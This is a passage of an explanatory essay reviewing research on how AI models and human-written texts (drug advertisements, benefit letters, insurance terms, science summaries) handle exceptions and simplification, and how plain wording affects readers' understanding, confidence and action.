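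These rates include some changes that few readers would mind. One original reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine, and the summary put this in the present tense. This change counts as a broader claim, just as the loss of details about dulaglutide does.

When the prompt included a general instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know the cause, though they suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may produce broad summaries because they give too much credence to unqualified statements such as "parental warmth is protective".

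The closest later test used newer models but measured a slightly different effect. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them small (including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku), rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Another model rated whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original, and the researchers checked its ratings against the judgements of 129 people. The level of certainty changed in 30% of rewrites by GPT-5.4-nano and 49% by Llama 3.3 70B, with the other three models in between. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

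How often models changed the certainty of findings depended on the kind of rewriting. Claude 4.5 Haiku changed the certainty of 75% of findings when asked to report them in the style of *The New York Times*, compared with 48% when it only paraphrased them. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying radiology findings for patients than when paraphrasing. The study shows that small models still tended to strengthen claims in 2026, but it covers hedges such as "may" rather than how often models drop conditions. It also doesn't show how the largest models of late 2026 would handle hedges or conditions.

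GPT-5, a larger model from 2025, made a related mistake. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* tested it on questions that systematic reviews had already answered, including whether fixing the shoulder blade surgically improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its explanation acknowledged that no randomised trials existed.

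### Missing knowledge and poor selection

By autumn 2026 the best models could apply many US tax and benefit rules correctly when they had all the facts. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) has models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households and compares the results with those of PolicyEngine's own software. On 30 September, GPT-6 Sol matched the software's results exactly 95.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 93.7%. Both models had come out that month. The calculations involve exceptions as well as main rules, so a model that scores 95% can apply a great many exceptions correctly.

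High scores on calculations don't guarantee correct answers to everyday questions. The day before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Full Fact also found outdated figures and policies presented as current. Such errors come from missing or outdated knowledge, as do the old SNAP limits in the mid-2024 answers and, most likely, the invented bar on Guardian's Allowance. Giving chatbots access to the current official page should correct many of them.

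That access would not have fixed the answer to the charity. The charity's deadline depended on its legal form, but the answer included neither a question about the form nor a deadline for each one. The dulaglutide summary and GPT-5's "yes" on shoulder surgery are also failures of selection, since the missing limits were in the prompt or in the model's own explanation. GPT-5's "only your income matters" is probably another, because SNAP's rules for students and noncitizens are well known and easy to find. PolicyBench can't detect this kind of failure because its questions are about amounts for a fully described household, so they don't test which exceptions a model mentions when a user's circumstances are unknown.

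Some errors could be of either kind. Qwen3 may have lacked the information that Scotland has its own maternity grant, or it may have had it and not connected it with the woman's region. The same is true of the chatbots that gave one rule for the whole UK. A direct follow-up, such as "Is the Sure Start Maternity Grant available in Scotland?", would help distinguish the two. If the model answers no, it had the exception and failed to use it, and giving it the rule again is unlikely to be enough.

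## What shorter and plainer text does to understanding and action

A writer, human or machine, can simplify an answer about a rule by using easier words and sentences, arranging the same facts in a better layout, or leaving some facts out. Only leaving facts out can remove an exception.

Many experiments make text shorter and plainer at the same time. If an agency replaces a dense two-page letter with a clear one-page letter that leaves out exceptions, and more people respond, the easier wording may explain the whole increase. The result wouldn't show that the agency was right to cut the exceptions.

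### Easier wording

In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested the effect of wording on its own. Across about 10 million words of text, contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs and unusual capital letters than nine other kinds of English. They also had far more centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt another clause in the middle. The researchers then ran two experiments with 184 people, using contract excerpts with and without these features. People understood and remembered more of the plainer excerpts, and centre-embedding hurt their memory more than the other features did.

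Drafters often put exceptions between a subject and its verb. In this invented clause about SNAP, the reader has to remember "assets" until reaching "exceed": "A household whose countable assets, unless the state has elected to disregard them, exceed $3,000 shall be ineligible." A plainer version is "A household with more than $3,000 in savings can't get SNAP. This limit doesn't apply if the state ignores savings." It is two words longer and keeps the exception.

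In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the same three researchers found that lawyers, too, understood and recalled less of contracts written in complex language. The lawyers also rated the plain versions as equally enforceable, though lawyers sometimes defend their style as necessary for precision. So a writer can usually make an exception easier to read without dropping it.

That depends on a careful rewrite, though. The researchers' plain versions kept the original meaning. A language model told to use plain language may preserve meaning less reliably, since the models that Belem and colleagues tested often changed how certain a finding sounded even when only paraphrasing it.

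### Better layout

A fact box is a short table comparing outcomes for people who have a treatment and people who don't. Earlier studies had reported good results for fact boxes, but most compared them with material that contained different information, which could have explained the results. One used official drug leaflets, which are long and hard to read.

*Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) reports a trial that compared the same content in a table, called a fact box, and in paragraphs. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal approved the plan before the data were collected. The trial randomly assigned 2,305 UK residents to read about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults in one of the two formats. Participants then answered 12 questions with the material still in view. Fact box readers got 79.6%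 right and paragraph readers 69.7%. The advantage was similar at all levels of education and may have been largest for people who were weakest with numbers.

About six weeks later, 1,666 of the participants answered the same questions from memory. Scores fell to 29.8% for the fact box and 27.7% for the paragraphs. When people saw the material again, the gap widened to 12 points (77.5% against 65.4%). The fact box mostly helped people find and use facts in front of them and did little for their memory. For someone reading an answer on a screen, finding and using the facts matters more than remembering them.

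Paragraph readers felt almost exactly as well informed as fact box readers, even though they made more mistakes. People apparently can't rely on feeling well informed to judge whether a format has helped them understand.

The trial also hints that few readers look for their own exceptions. The figures were for broad groups, such as children with ear infections, but only 29 of the 1,519 people who left comments asked for details such as how results differed by age or medical history. Commenting was optional, so others may have wondered without writing it down. Still, if an assistant mentions exceptions only when people ask about them, it may often leave out ones that matter to the asker.

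A branching answer could use the same layout. For the SNAP question, a table could have one row for the states where $10,000 is over the limit and another for the rest. Brick and colleagues didn't test that use, because their participants never had to work out which row applied to them.

### Fewer risks in drug advertisements

Television advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States must state the drug's major risks. Each risk matters to some viewers, but listing it takes up everyone's attention. Someone answering a question about SNAP faces much the same problem with exceptions. An experiment on shorter risk lists is therefore the closest available test of leaving out exceptions.

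Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, recruited US adults who reported having depression, insomnia or high cholesterol, 500 for each condition. Each person watched a television advertisement for a drug for their own condition and then filled in a questionnaire. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these advertisements, commissioned the study.

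Researchers made four versions of each advertisement by changing the soundtrack. Viewers heard either the original list of risks or a shorter list of those that could do grave harm or that a patient could do something about. Each list had one version with a notice that the advertisement did not include all the risks and one version without it.

*FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info* (Mezher, 2017) gives the length of each list. The scores below are for the serious and actionable risks, which were in both lists. Recall means naming a risk from memory, and recognition means identifying it when shown.

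| Advertisement | Risks listed, original → short | Recalled, original → short | Recognised, original → short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilify (depression) | 17 → 8 | 12% → 16% | 68% → 73% |
| Lunesta (insomnia) | 11 → 6 | 20% → 24% | 70% → 75% |
| Crestor (high cholesterol) | 6 → 4 | 28% → 33% | 72% → 73% |

All the differences in scores are statistically significant except the one-point rise in recognition for Crestor. In the depression and insomnia groups, people who heard the short list also recognised more of the drug's benefits.

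The gains are small when counted in risks recalled. The short Abilify advertisement listed eight risks, nine fewer than the original. Viewers recalled about one of those eight after the original and about 1.3 after the short version. People who heard either version of the Lunesta or Crestor advertisement also remembered little more than one serious risk.

The scores also don't reflect that viewers of the short Abilify advertisement had no chance to learn about the nine omitted risks. If one of the nine was a side effect that would make a particular viewer stop taking the drug, she was worse informed, whatever the group's average score. An experiment on SNAP answers would have the same problem if it tested readers only on the exceptions left in the answer.

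Betts and colleagues suggest that the notice could make up for some of this. After a correction for guessing, between 63% and 70% of people recognised it, and it did not harm their understanding of the risks and benefits. But roughly a third missed it, even though it was spoken and shown on screen. Those who noticed it learned that other risks existed but not whether any applied to them, so in that respect it is more like a disclaimer than a condition.

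### Objections to the experiment

The consumer group Public Citizen opposed using the study to justify shorter lists. Its *Comments on Knowledge Ecology International’s August 3, 2020, Citizen Petition* (2020) points out that the short and original lists differed in more than length. The short ones began by warning of "serious reactions" or, for Abilify, "severe, life-threatening reactions", while the originals began more mildly, for example with "Crestor is not right for everyone". A frightening first sentence could make people listen more closely, which might explain some or all of the improvement.

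This is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to know the effect of length alone. The experiment needed another version, with the harsh opening and the full list, to separate the effect of length from the effect of the opening.

Public Citizen also objects that viewers heard the specific risks but didn't read them. An earlier FDA study had found that people understood more when they heard and read the risks at the same time. Public Citizen argues that text on screen might have reduced the difference between the long and short lists. That is plausible, but nobody tested it in this experiment. The objection limits where the result applies but doesn't show that the result was wrong for spoken lists.

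No improvement in recall or recognition exceeded five percentage points, and even viewers of the short lists recalled at most a third of the serious risks. Public Citizen concludes that television advertisements convey risk poorly at any length. The figures support that conclusion at least as well as they support shortening the list.

The choice of participants matters less, because random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the versions. In its plan for the study, the FDA described the participants as a convenience sample from an online panel, unsuitable for estimating how the whole population would respond. The exact percentages could differ among people half-watching television at home.

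### Emphasis as an alternative to cutting

Another set of experiments supports shorter lists for a different reason, but also offers an alternative to shortening them. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) suspected that people average the severity of the side effects they hear about, so adding dry mouth to a list that includes stroke would make the drug seem safer.

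In one study, 804 people heard either a 78-second advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta or a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe. The effect was small, but it appeared again with printed advertisements for other drugs and with a fact box for Abilify. According to the paper's summary, this also makes drugs more attractive to consumers, but the evidence for that is weaker. The longer lists had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drugs, only an indirect one through their ratings of severity.

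The Cymbalta result on memory contradicts the finding by Betts and colleagues. People who heard the full version remembered more of the major side effects, an average of 3.18 compared with 2.78 for the shorter version. Perhaps dropping three minor items is too small a cut to help memory, while dropping nine of 17 is enough. The harsher opening in the Betts study could also explain the disagreement. Either way, we can't assume that every deletion helps people remember what is left.

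In the last experiment, some people saw a complete list with the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in smaller black type. They rated the side effects as severely as people who saw only the major ones did, so emphasising the major side effects had the same effect on judgement as leaving out the minor ones. Public Citizen cites this result to support complete lists that make the serious risks more prominent.

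Any patient taking a drug might get a dry mouth or have a stroke, so it makes some sense to form one overall impression of the drug. Exceptions to a rule are different because each applies only to certain people. A Texan has no reason to average the Texas asset limit with the rule for students. The simpler finding that readers give more weight to what the writer makes prominent still applies, so an answer could put the 11 states in its first sentence and the rarer exceptions in a short list below.

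### US regulators choose longer lists

The US government plans to require much longer lists of risks in broadcast drug ads. Since 1997, the FDA has let these ads state only the major risks if they tell viewers where to find the rest, such as on a website or through a toll-free number. In September 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called this a loophole that let companies withhold safety information and announced plans to end it.

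*FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that without this standard, broadcast drug advertisements would need to include a summary of all side effects and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug). For many drugs, the summary runs to several pages. The government planned to publish the proposal in December 2026. Zywicki (2026) described it on 11 November as still in its early stages in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, an opinion piece against the rule.

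The plan reverses the direction of earlier policy. In its 2015 guidance on print advertisements, the FDA preferred a brief summary of the most important risks to an exhaustive list, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). Citeline's *DTC Print Ads* reports that the agency thought the wording of package inserts was too technical for consumers and suggested a fact box or questions and answers instead. The advice changed the wording, layout and amount of content together.

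The government argues that patients need complete safety information to make an informed decision. Opponents reply that the advertisements would become too long to broadcast and too dense to follow. Jason Cober, a former FDA project manager, cites the 2018 study in support of the present system (Eglovitch, 2026, *Experts*). The study is only indirect evidence, because nobody in the experiment heard anything like several pages of warnings. Its longest list had 17 risks and fitted into a normal advertisement. If a list of 17 is harder to remember than a list of eight, a much longer one is likely to be harder still, but the study didn't measure by how much.

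Public Citizen has won part of what it wanted. Citeline's *Rx Drug TV Ads Must Present ‘Major Statement’ Simultaneously* describes a rule requiring television drug ads to show the major risks as text while a voice reads them. The rule still permits upbeat music during the reading, which Public Citizen wanted the FDA to ban. In July 2026 the group asked the FDA to prohibit all consumer advertising of prescription drugs, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*.

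### Letters about unclaimed money

Understanding an answer is useful mainly if the reader acts on it. Several field experiments have measured action directly, usually by changing an official letter and counting how many people respond.

For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Bhargava and Manoli worked with the IRS to write to 35,050 people who had filed a tax return but had not claimed the earned income tax credit, even after a first notice. The unclaimed money came to $26 million, or about $740 each. Their working paper, *Why are Benefits Left on the Table?*, reports that 14% responded just because another letter arrived. Simplifying the mailing added nine percentage points, and displaying the size of the benefit added eight more. Messages meant to reduce stigma did not help.

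These are large effects for a change to a letter. The simpler mailing had both a cleaner layout and less text, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the gain. The mailing kept the eligibility rules. According to Bhargava and Manoli's registry entry (2016), it included a worksheet with a series of eligibility questions, so readers could check the conditions after the notice had caught their interest.

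The IRS had also used tax returns to choose recipients who were likely to qualify, so an encouraging letter was right for most of them. No one has screened the people who ask a chatbot about the same credit, and an equally encouraging answer would reach many who don't qualify.

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment that used similar screening, with 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were likely eligible for SNAP but not receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those told they were likely eligible and 18% of those also offered help with the application. Some people had evidently been missing out because they didn't know they could qualify. But even in the group offered help, more than four-fifths did not enrol.

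Later letters about tax credits did much worse. In six experiments with about a million observations, Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues varied the messages' content, design, sender and delivery method (*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, 2022). They found no evidence that any of this led more households to file a return or claim the credit. An earlier conference abstract, *Take-up of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, describes three large experiments in California that appear to belong to the same project. The researchers varied the messages to separate the effort of learning about the credit from the effort of claiming it and from psychological barriers such as stigma.

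The most likely reason for the different results is that the two groups had to do different amounts of work to claim. Bhargava and Manoli's readers had already filed a tax return and could claim by completing a short worksheet. Many of the Californians had not filed, so they would have had to prepare a whole return, and a clearer letter doesn't reduce that work.

### Court dates and cash drawers

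People sometimes understand a rule but forget to follow it. In New York City, people accused of minor offences received a summons that made the court date easy to overlook. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah studied a new form that put the date, time and place at the top and stated clearly that missing court could lead to an arrest warrant. Failures to appear fell by 13%.

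The new form changed the wording and layout and made the most serious consequence easier to see, without simplifying the obligation or hiding an exception to it. In a separate randomised trial, text message reminders reduced failures to appear in court by 21%, from about 38% to 30%. People needed to learn very little from the reminders. Their advantage over even a perfectly clear form was that they arrived at the right time.

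In *Keeping It Simple* (2014), Drexler, Fischer and Schoar tested the effect of reducing the content itself. They worked with 1,193 small business owners who were clients of a bank in the Dominican Republic. Some were offered a standard accounting course, others were offered a course of simple rules, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers, and the rest got no training. Owners offered the simple course became more likely to keep records and to separate their accounts, by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points depending on the practice. The standard course had no significant effect on such practices.

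This is the best field evidence here that people can act better when they are taught less, but it doesn't show that leaving exceptions out of a rule is usually safe. Keeping cash in two drawers may be unnecessary for some shops, but it will rarely hurt one. Telling everyone that SNAP ignores savings will mislead nearly every Texan who has $10,000. A rule of thumb works well when following it in the wrong case does little harm, which isn't true of many rules with legal exceptions.

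### When a condition puts people off

The field experiments so far compare clear messages with unclear ones, or more teaching with less, so they don't show what happens when a writer adds a true condition to a clear offer. The closest evidence comes from the University of Michigan, which tested two ways of offering free tuition to high-achieving students from low-income families.

*The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) compares two offers of free tuition. Some students received a guarantee that didn't require them to prove their income. Others would get free tuition only if they showed financial need through the usual aid forms. The guarantee substantially increased both applications and enrolment. The conditional offer had a much smaller effect on applications and none on enrolment, even though most of the students who received it could expect to meet the condition.

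So a condition can deter people who satisfy it. But the condition here was real. Students had to complete forms and could not be certain of the result, so the wording may have been only part of what deterred them. An assistant that left out the condition would not spare anyone the forms. It could do more good by keeping the condition and adding how likely the asker is to qualify, such as "Most families with your income meet this test."

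Unlike these students, the Californian who reads about SNAP asset limits can find out from a list of states that the condition doesn't apply to her. The Michigan result suggests that uncertainty is a large part of what deters people from applying. If so, "unless you live in Texas" should deter her less than "you may not be eligible". No experiment described here has compared how many people apply after reading each wording.

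There is even less evidence on whether stating an exception prevents wrong claims. The benefit to the people the exception covers is easy to explain but largely unmeasured so far. The tax credit and SNAP experiments were designed to find people who qualified but had not claimed, and they concentrated on people who were likely to qualify. We can learn little from them about how many Texans would skip a pointless application if they were told about an exception.

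### Why better understanding may change nothing

As Brick and colleagues expected, their fact boxes did not change decisions overall. In the first survey, 63.4% of fact box readers and 61.3% of paragraph readers would have recommended the treatment to a relative, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both treatments had modest benefits and some harms, so a person could understand the figures better and still reasonably reach the same decision. The average can also stay the same when people change their minds in opposite directions.

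Rule-based questions usually have right answers, so better understanding ought to matter more. A person who learns that her state ignores savings when deciding who qualifies for SNAP has one less reason not to apply. But she may still lack the time to fill in the forms, miss the interview or decide that the amount isn't worth it. In the Pennsylvania experiment, information plus help with the application raised enrolment by seven percentage points more than information alone.

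Action can also improve without better understanding. The New Yorkers who got text messages may have known no more about court procedure than those who did not. Response rates are therefore a poor test of an answer about a rule. A confident, incomplete "yes" might produce more SNAP applications than an accurate answer, including more that the state will reject. Comparing the two answers would require counting correct applications and correct decisions not to apply, separately for people to whom each exception does and does not apply.

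### From a leaflet to a conversation

The people who wrote these letters and advertisements had to choose one text for thousands of readers. An assistant answers one person, who has often already mentioned a fact that determines which rules apply. If she writes that she lives in Ohio, the assistant can drop the list of states with asset limits without leaving out anything she needs. The same cut in a leaflet would mislead readers in other states. Much of the conflict between short and complete text comes from not knowing who is reading, so a conversation can reduce that conflict.

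It can't remove it, because people don't know which facts matter. The permanent resident who asked Emma about an eight-month trip had no reason to mention citizenship. The few comments about age and medical history in the fact box trial suggest the same.

Unlike a television viewer, someone who asks a question has also chosen the subject. She is probably paying more attention and can reread the answer, so the very low recall in the drug experiment is a poor guide to what she will learn from a written answer. The fact box scores with the text in view are closer to her situation, and they are better evidence for improving the layout than for shortening the text. The drug experiment is more relevant to an assistant that speaks its answers aloud, because the user has no table to look at and must remember each exception after hearing it.

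The order of information transfers more easily to a chatbot. The simplified tax credit mailing put the offer first and let people work through the conditions on a worksheet. A chatbot can likewise give the likely result first, then each condition that could change it in its own sentence. Unlike a leaflet, it can also turn a condition into a question and wait for the reply.

None of the trials can show how long a written answer can get before people stop reading. The participants in the fact box trial were paid to answer questions about what they read, and the advertisements played to the end whether or not anyone was listening. Someone asking an assistant about her savings on her phone can stop after the first line. If the exception that applies to her is in the fifth paragraph, she may be no better off than if the assistant had left it out.

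## Why easy text makes readers too confident

Plain wording usually helps people understand a text, but it can also make them surer of their own judgement than they should be. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. They have studied it mostly with science texts, asking readers how credible the text is, how confident they are in judging its claim themselves, and whether they would decide without consulting an expert. If the effect extends to rules, someone who gets a plain answer about her benefits may trust it too readily and never ask about an exception it leaves out.

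### Familiar words for a complex subject

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes the original experiment, which the three researchers published with a colleague in 2012. Non-experts read short medical texts arguing that one thing causes another. Each text had one version with many technical terms and another that put those terms in familiar words. The medical issue was equally complex in both versions, so judging the easy one took as much expertise as judging the difficult one.

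Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement, and were less inclined to consult an expert. The familiar words helped them understand the claims but didn't help them check whether the claims were true.

*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment that used real articles. In it, 73 German adults read about a friend's health question, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read an article on the subject from either a publication for medical experts or the mainstream press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. They rated both kinds of article as credible, but after the press articles they agreed more with the claims, felt more confident, and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

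Using real articles made the test more realistic but its results harder to interpret. The expert articles kept technical detail that the press articles lacked, so the missing detail may have raised readers' confidence as much as the easy wording did. The researchers didn't want science writing to become harder. Their paper, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, calls informing the public important, provided that people don't "overlook the limitations of their own epistemic capabilities".

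### Two explanations

When a text is easy to read, readers may think its subject is simple too. Someone who easily follows a paragraph about blood pressure may conclude that blood pressure is easy to understand and that she now knows enough to judge claims about it.

Readers may also think a text is true because it is easy to read. Text that takes little effort feels familiar, and people tend to believe what feels familiar. This happens even with single words. Van Boom, Desmet and Van Dam (2016), in *If It's Easy to Read, It's Easy to Claim*, cite experiments in which people thought food additives were less risky if their names were easy to pronounce, and expected fictional shares with easier names to perform better.

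The two explanations suggest different remedies. A warning that the subject is complex might change the mind of a reader who thinks it is simple. The warning would do less for a reader whose confidence comes from how easy the text is to read, because the text is still just as easy to read afterward.

### Plain summaries in video

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, tested for the effect in animated videos. They recruited 179 students in German-language degree programmes, none studying psychology. Each student watched four videos, each about two minutes long, summarising studies in social and political psychology. One group's videos used the studies' scientific abstracts, with terms such as "hierarchical regression", and the other group's used plain language summaries of the same studies.

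The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some students in each group first watched a four-and-a-half-minute "debiasing" video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it. After each summary, all students rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Scientific → plain | Effect size (partial η²) | Without → with debiasing video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is trustworthy | 4.56 → 5.16 | 0.072 | 4.90 → 4.75 |
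| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.11 → 3.52 | 0.028 | 3.33 → 3.26 |
| I can decide without further information | 2.92 → 3.14 | 0.010 | 3.03 → 2.99 |

Partial η² measures the share of variation in ratings associated with the type of summary, after excluding variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. The plain summaries therefore had a medium effect on credibility and a small one on confidence. The difference in willingness to decide without further information was not statistically significant, and neither was any effect of the debiasing video.

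Salzmann and colleagues suggest that the wording of the third statement made students cautious because it gave talking to an expert as an example of further information. Students who saw the plain summaries were also just as interested in reading the full paper or watching another video on the topic. So this experiment gives little sign that easy text stops people from looking further.

Students who saw plain summaries were more confident than the others in their ability to evaluate the studies, but they still rated it at 3.52, below the middle of the scale. No one tested whether they could in fact evaluate the studies, so the view that their confidence rose too far rests on the assumption that people without training can't judge research from a two-minute summary.

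Training could still work, even though the debiasing video failed. Videos that reduced other biases ran for 30 minutes or more and used everyday examples, while these students watched a short one unsupervised. But few people with a question about SNAP would sit through even four and a half minutes of training before reading the answer.

### Warnings that only partly work

Scharrer and various colleagues have tried four kinds of warning, which Salzmann and colleagues review.

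| What readers learned | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is complex | The easiness effect shrank | It did not disappear |
| The claim is controversial | Easy wording had less effect on agreement and on trust in one's own decision | Its effects on credibility and on the wish to consult an expert |
| The source is not credible | No reported reduction in the effect | Easy text kept its advantage |
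| Fact-checkers dispute the text | Readers agreed less, found the text less credible and wanted an expert more | Easy text was still more persuasive than difficult text |

Warning readers that a topic was complex reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. The reduction suggests that some readers mistake a simple text for a simple subject. The overconfidence that remained suggests there are other causes too, unless many readers ignored the warning or didn't believe it.

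The fact-checkers' label made people more sceptical without removing the advantage of easy text. The claims in that experiment were false, so scepticism was the right response. A similar label on a correct answer about SNAP could make people doubt something true, and so could general disclaimers on AI answers. None of the four warnings gave readers a condition to check.

### When easy wording doesn't persuade

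Readers' existing beliefs can limit the effect. In their 2021 experiment, Scharrer and colleagues gave four texts to each of 43 students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Two texts fitted this belief, for example by blaming methane emissions from human activity, and two contradicted it, for example by blaming changes in the sun. In each pair, one text explained its claim in easy language and the other in technical language.

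When the claim matched the students' beliefs, easy wording raised the author's credibility from 3.95 to 5.40 on a seven-point scale. Students' trust in their own judgement rose from 3.51 to 4.56, and their wish to consult an expert fell from 4.86 to 3.88. When the claim contradicted their beliefs, easy wording had no significant effect on any of these measures, although a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 43. Scharrer and colleagues think the contradiction reminded students how little they knew about the subject.

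People who ask about a rule often have a guess about the answer. If the climate result applies here too, a plain "yes" would most increase the confidence of people who already expected a yes, and they may be the least likely to look for an exception. This is speculative, because the students held firm views on a famous controversy, while most people have no such views about asset limits.

Scharrer and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael on government policies, a subject closer to rules. Simple wording raised people's ratings of policies they agreed with and lowered their ratings of policies they opposed. But the simple wording may just have helped them see which policies they agreed with.

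In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), the easiness of a text had no effect on how trustworthy readers found it or its author. The 1,467 participants read four short research summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific the writing was. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. The researchers had registered their plan in advance and had more than eight times as many participants as the video study.

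This is good evidence against the claim that easy text is generally more credible. It is weaker evidence about readers' confidence in their own judgement, since a person can trust two texts equally and still feel better able to judge the one she understood. Salzmann and colleagues suggest that their cartoon format made even the technical abstracts look less scientific, which could explain why easiness mattered in their study.

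The result also means that technical language doesn't reliably make readers careful. Legal terms and section numbers might make an AI answer seem more trustworthy, even if the answer leaves out the exception that matters.

### From scientific claims to rules

In the science experiments, readers didn't know enough to judge the claims, so the researchers could treat added confidence as a mistake. But a short, correct statement of a settled rule may be all a reader needs. Suppose two women, one in Ohio and one in Texas, each have $10,000 in savings and read "Your savings won't count against you when you apply for SNAP." Both believe it, and neither calls an expert. Only the woman in Ohio is right, and a call would have wasted her time.

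The Texan is wrong because the answer left out an exception that covers her. If the general rule is correct and current, only she and others the exception covers are wrongly confident. But readers in both states see the same sentence, and its simple wording gives no sign that there is more to know.

Harder wording would make both women doubt the answer, although only the Texan has reason to. Naming Texas as an exception would warn her without reducing the Ohioan's justified confidence.

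Some rules are more like the science texts, because readers need expertise to apply them. An ordinary word can have a special legal sense, as "services" did for the swimmer's parents. A plain answer that relies on such a word can make people confident about a judgement they don't have the expertise to make.

### Easier insurance terms

Van Boom and colleagues tested easy and difficult legal wording with the same content. They randomly gave 1,542 people either the old terms of a Dutch car insurance policy or the insurer's own plainer rewrite. The rewrite was longer (about 2,580 words compared with 1,940), and people found it somewhat easier to understand (4.88 out of 7 compared with 4.45).

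Participants imagined skidding on ice at a roundabout and hitting another car. After consulting the terms, they estimated how much of the damage the insurer would pay, on a scale from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). The average was 4.67 with the easier terms and 4.53 with the harder ones. The effect was small (η² = 0.01), but most people already expected nearly full payment, so there was little room for a larger effect.

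The insurer then refused to pay, calling the accident "reckless driving". Both versions excluded reckless driving without defining it, so readers could not tell from either one who was right. Van Boom and colleagues chose this case so that a better understanding of the terms could not explain any difference in expectations. The easier wording still seems to have made people slightly more optimistic about the dispute.

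The easy wording had no direct effect on whether people would seek advice, complain or take legal action. People who expected a larger payment were more willing to do all three, but they may have differed from the others in many ways. The result on advice is also weak evidence on whether easy wording discourages people from consulting experts, because participants answered after the insurer had turned them down, when anyone would have had a reason to ask for help.

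### Confidence after reading half a rule

For *Read but Not Understood?* (2026), Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues asked 2,440 American homeowners whether a typical home insurance policy would cover various losses. Some answered from general knowledge, while others saw the relevant part of a standard policy and were told that the study was about people who read carefully. The table gives the share who answered correctly and the share who were very or extremely confident, adjusted for differences between the groups.

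| Loss | Covered? | Correct, without → with text | Confident, without → with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages the house | No | 39% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| Earthquake causes a fire | Yes | 62% → 37% | 46% → 55% |
| Customer of a home business falls on the path | No | 48% → 64% | 36% → 46% |
| Friend falls on the path | Yes | 52% → 66% | 39% → 46% |
| Termites nobody knew about collapse the deck | No | 39% → 20% | 32% → 57% |
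| Termites the owner knew about collapse the deck | No | 59% → 60% | 38% → 60% |
| Faulty switch starts a fire | Yes | 53% → 21% | 40% → 41% |

Reading the policy raised confidence in every case except the faulty switch, but it made answers less accurate in three cases. In those three, the start of the passage pointed to one answer and a later part reversed it. For example, the policy excludes earthquake damage but then restores cover for a fire that an earthquake causes. Schwarcz and colleagues did not track what people read, but they suspect that many stopped reading, or paid less attention, once they thought they had the answer.

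In the faulty switch case, an everyday word was misleading. The owner had seen the switch spark and decided not to use it, but it later caused a fire. The policy excludes "neglect", which seems to include leaving a dangerous switch unrepaired. A definition further down limits the word to failing to protect the property during and after a loss, so the policy covers the fire.

Schwarcz and colleagues write that they made the same mistake as many of their respondents. They first classified the deck with hidden termites as covered, because an early clause about insect damage seemed to settle the question. They learned from the answers of several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, that a later clause ruled out coverage.

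Among homeowners who read the earthquake passage, confident readers were still more likely to be right about the fire: 45% were, compared with 28% of the rest. But more than half of the confident readers were wrong. More experienced insurance buyers did no better in most of the cases.

Everyone who saw a text saw standard insurance language, so the study did not test easy wording. It does show that people can become more confident and less accurate when something earlier seems to have answered the question, even if the exception is in front of them. An AI answer that opens with an unqualified "yes" and mentions Texas four sentences later could have the same effect. "Yes, unless you live in Texas" puts the exception in the same sentence as the "yes", so a Texan is less likely to stop reading before reaching it.

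### Legal advice from AI

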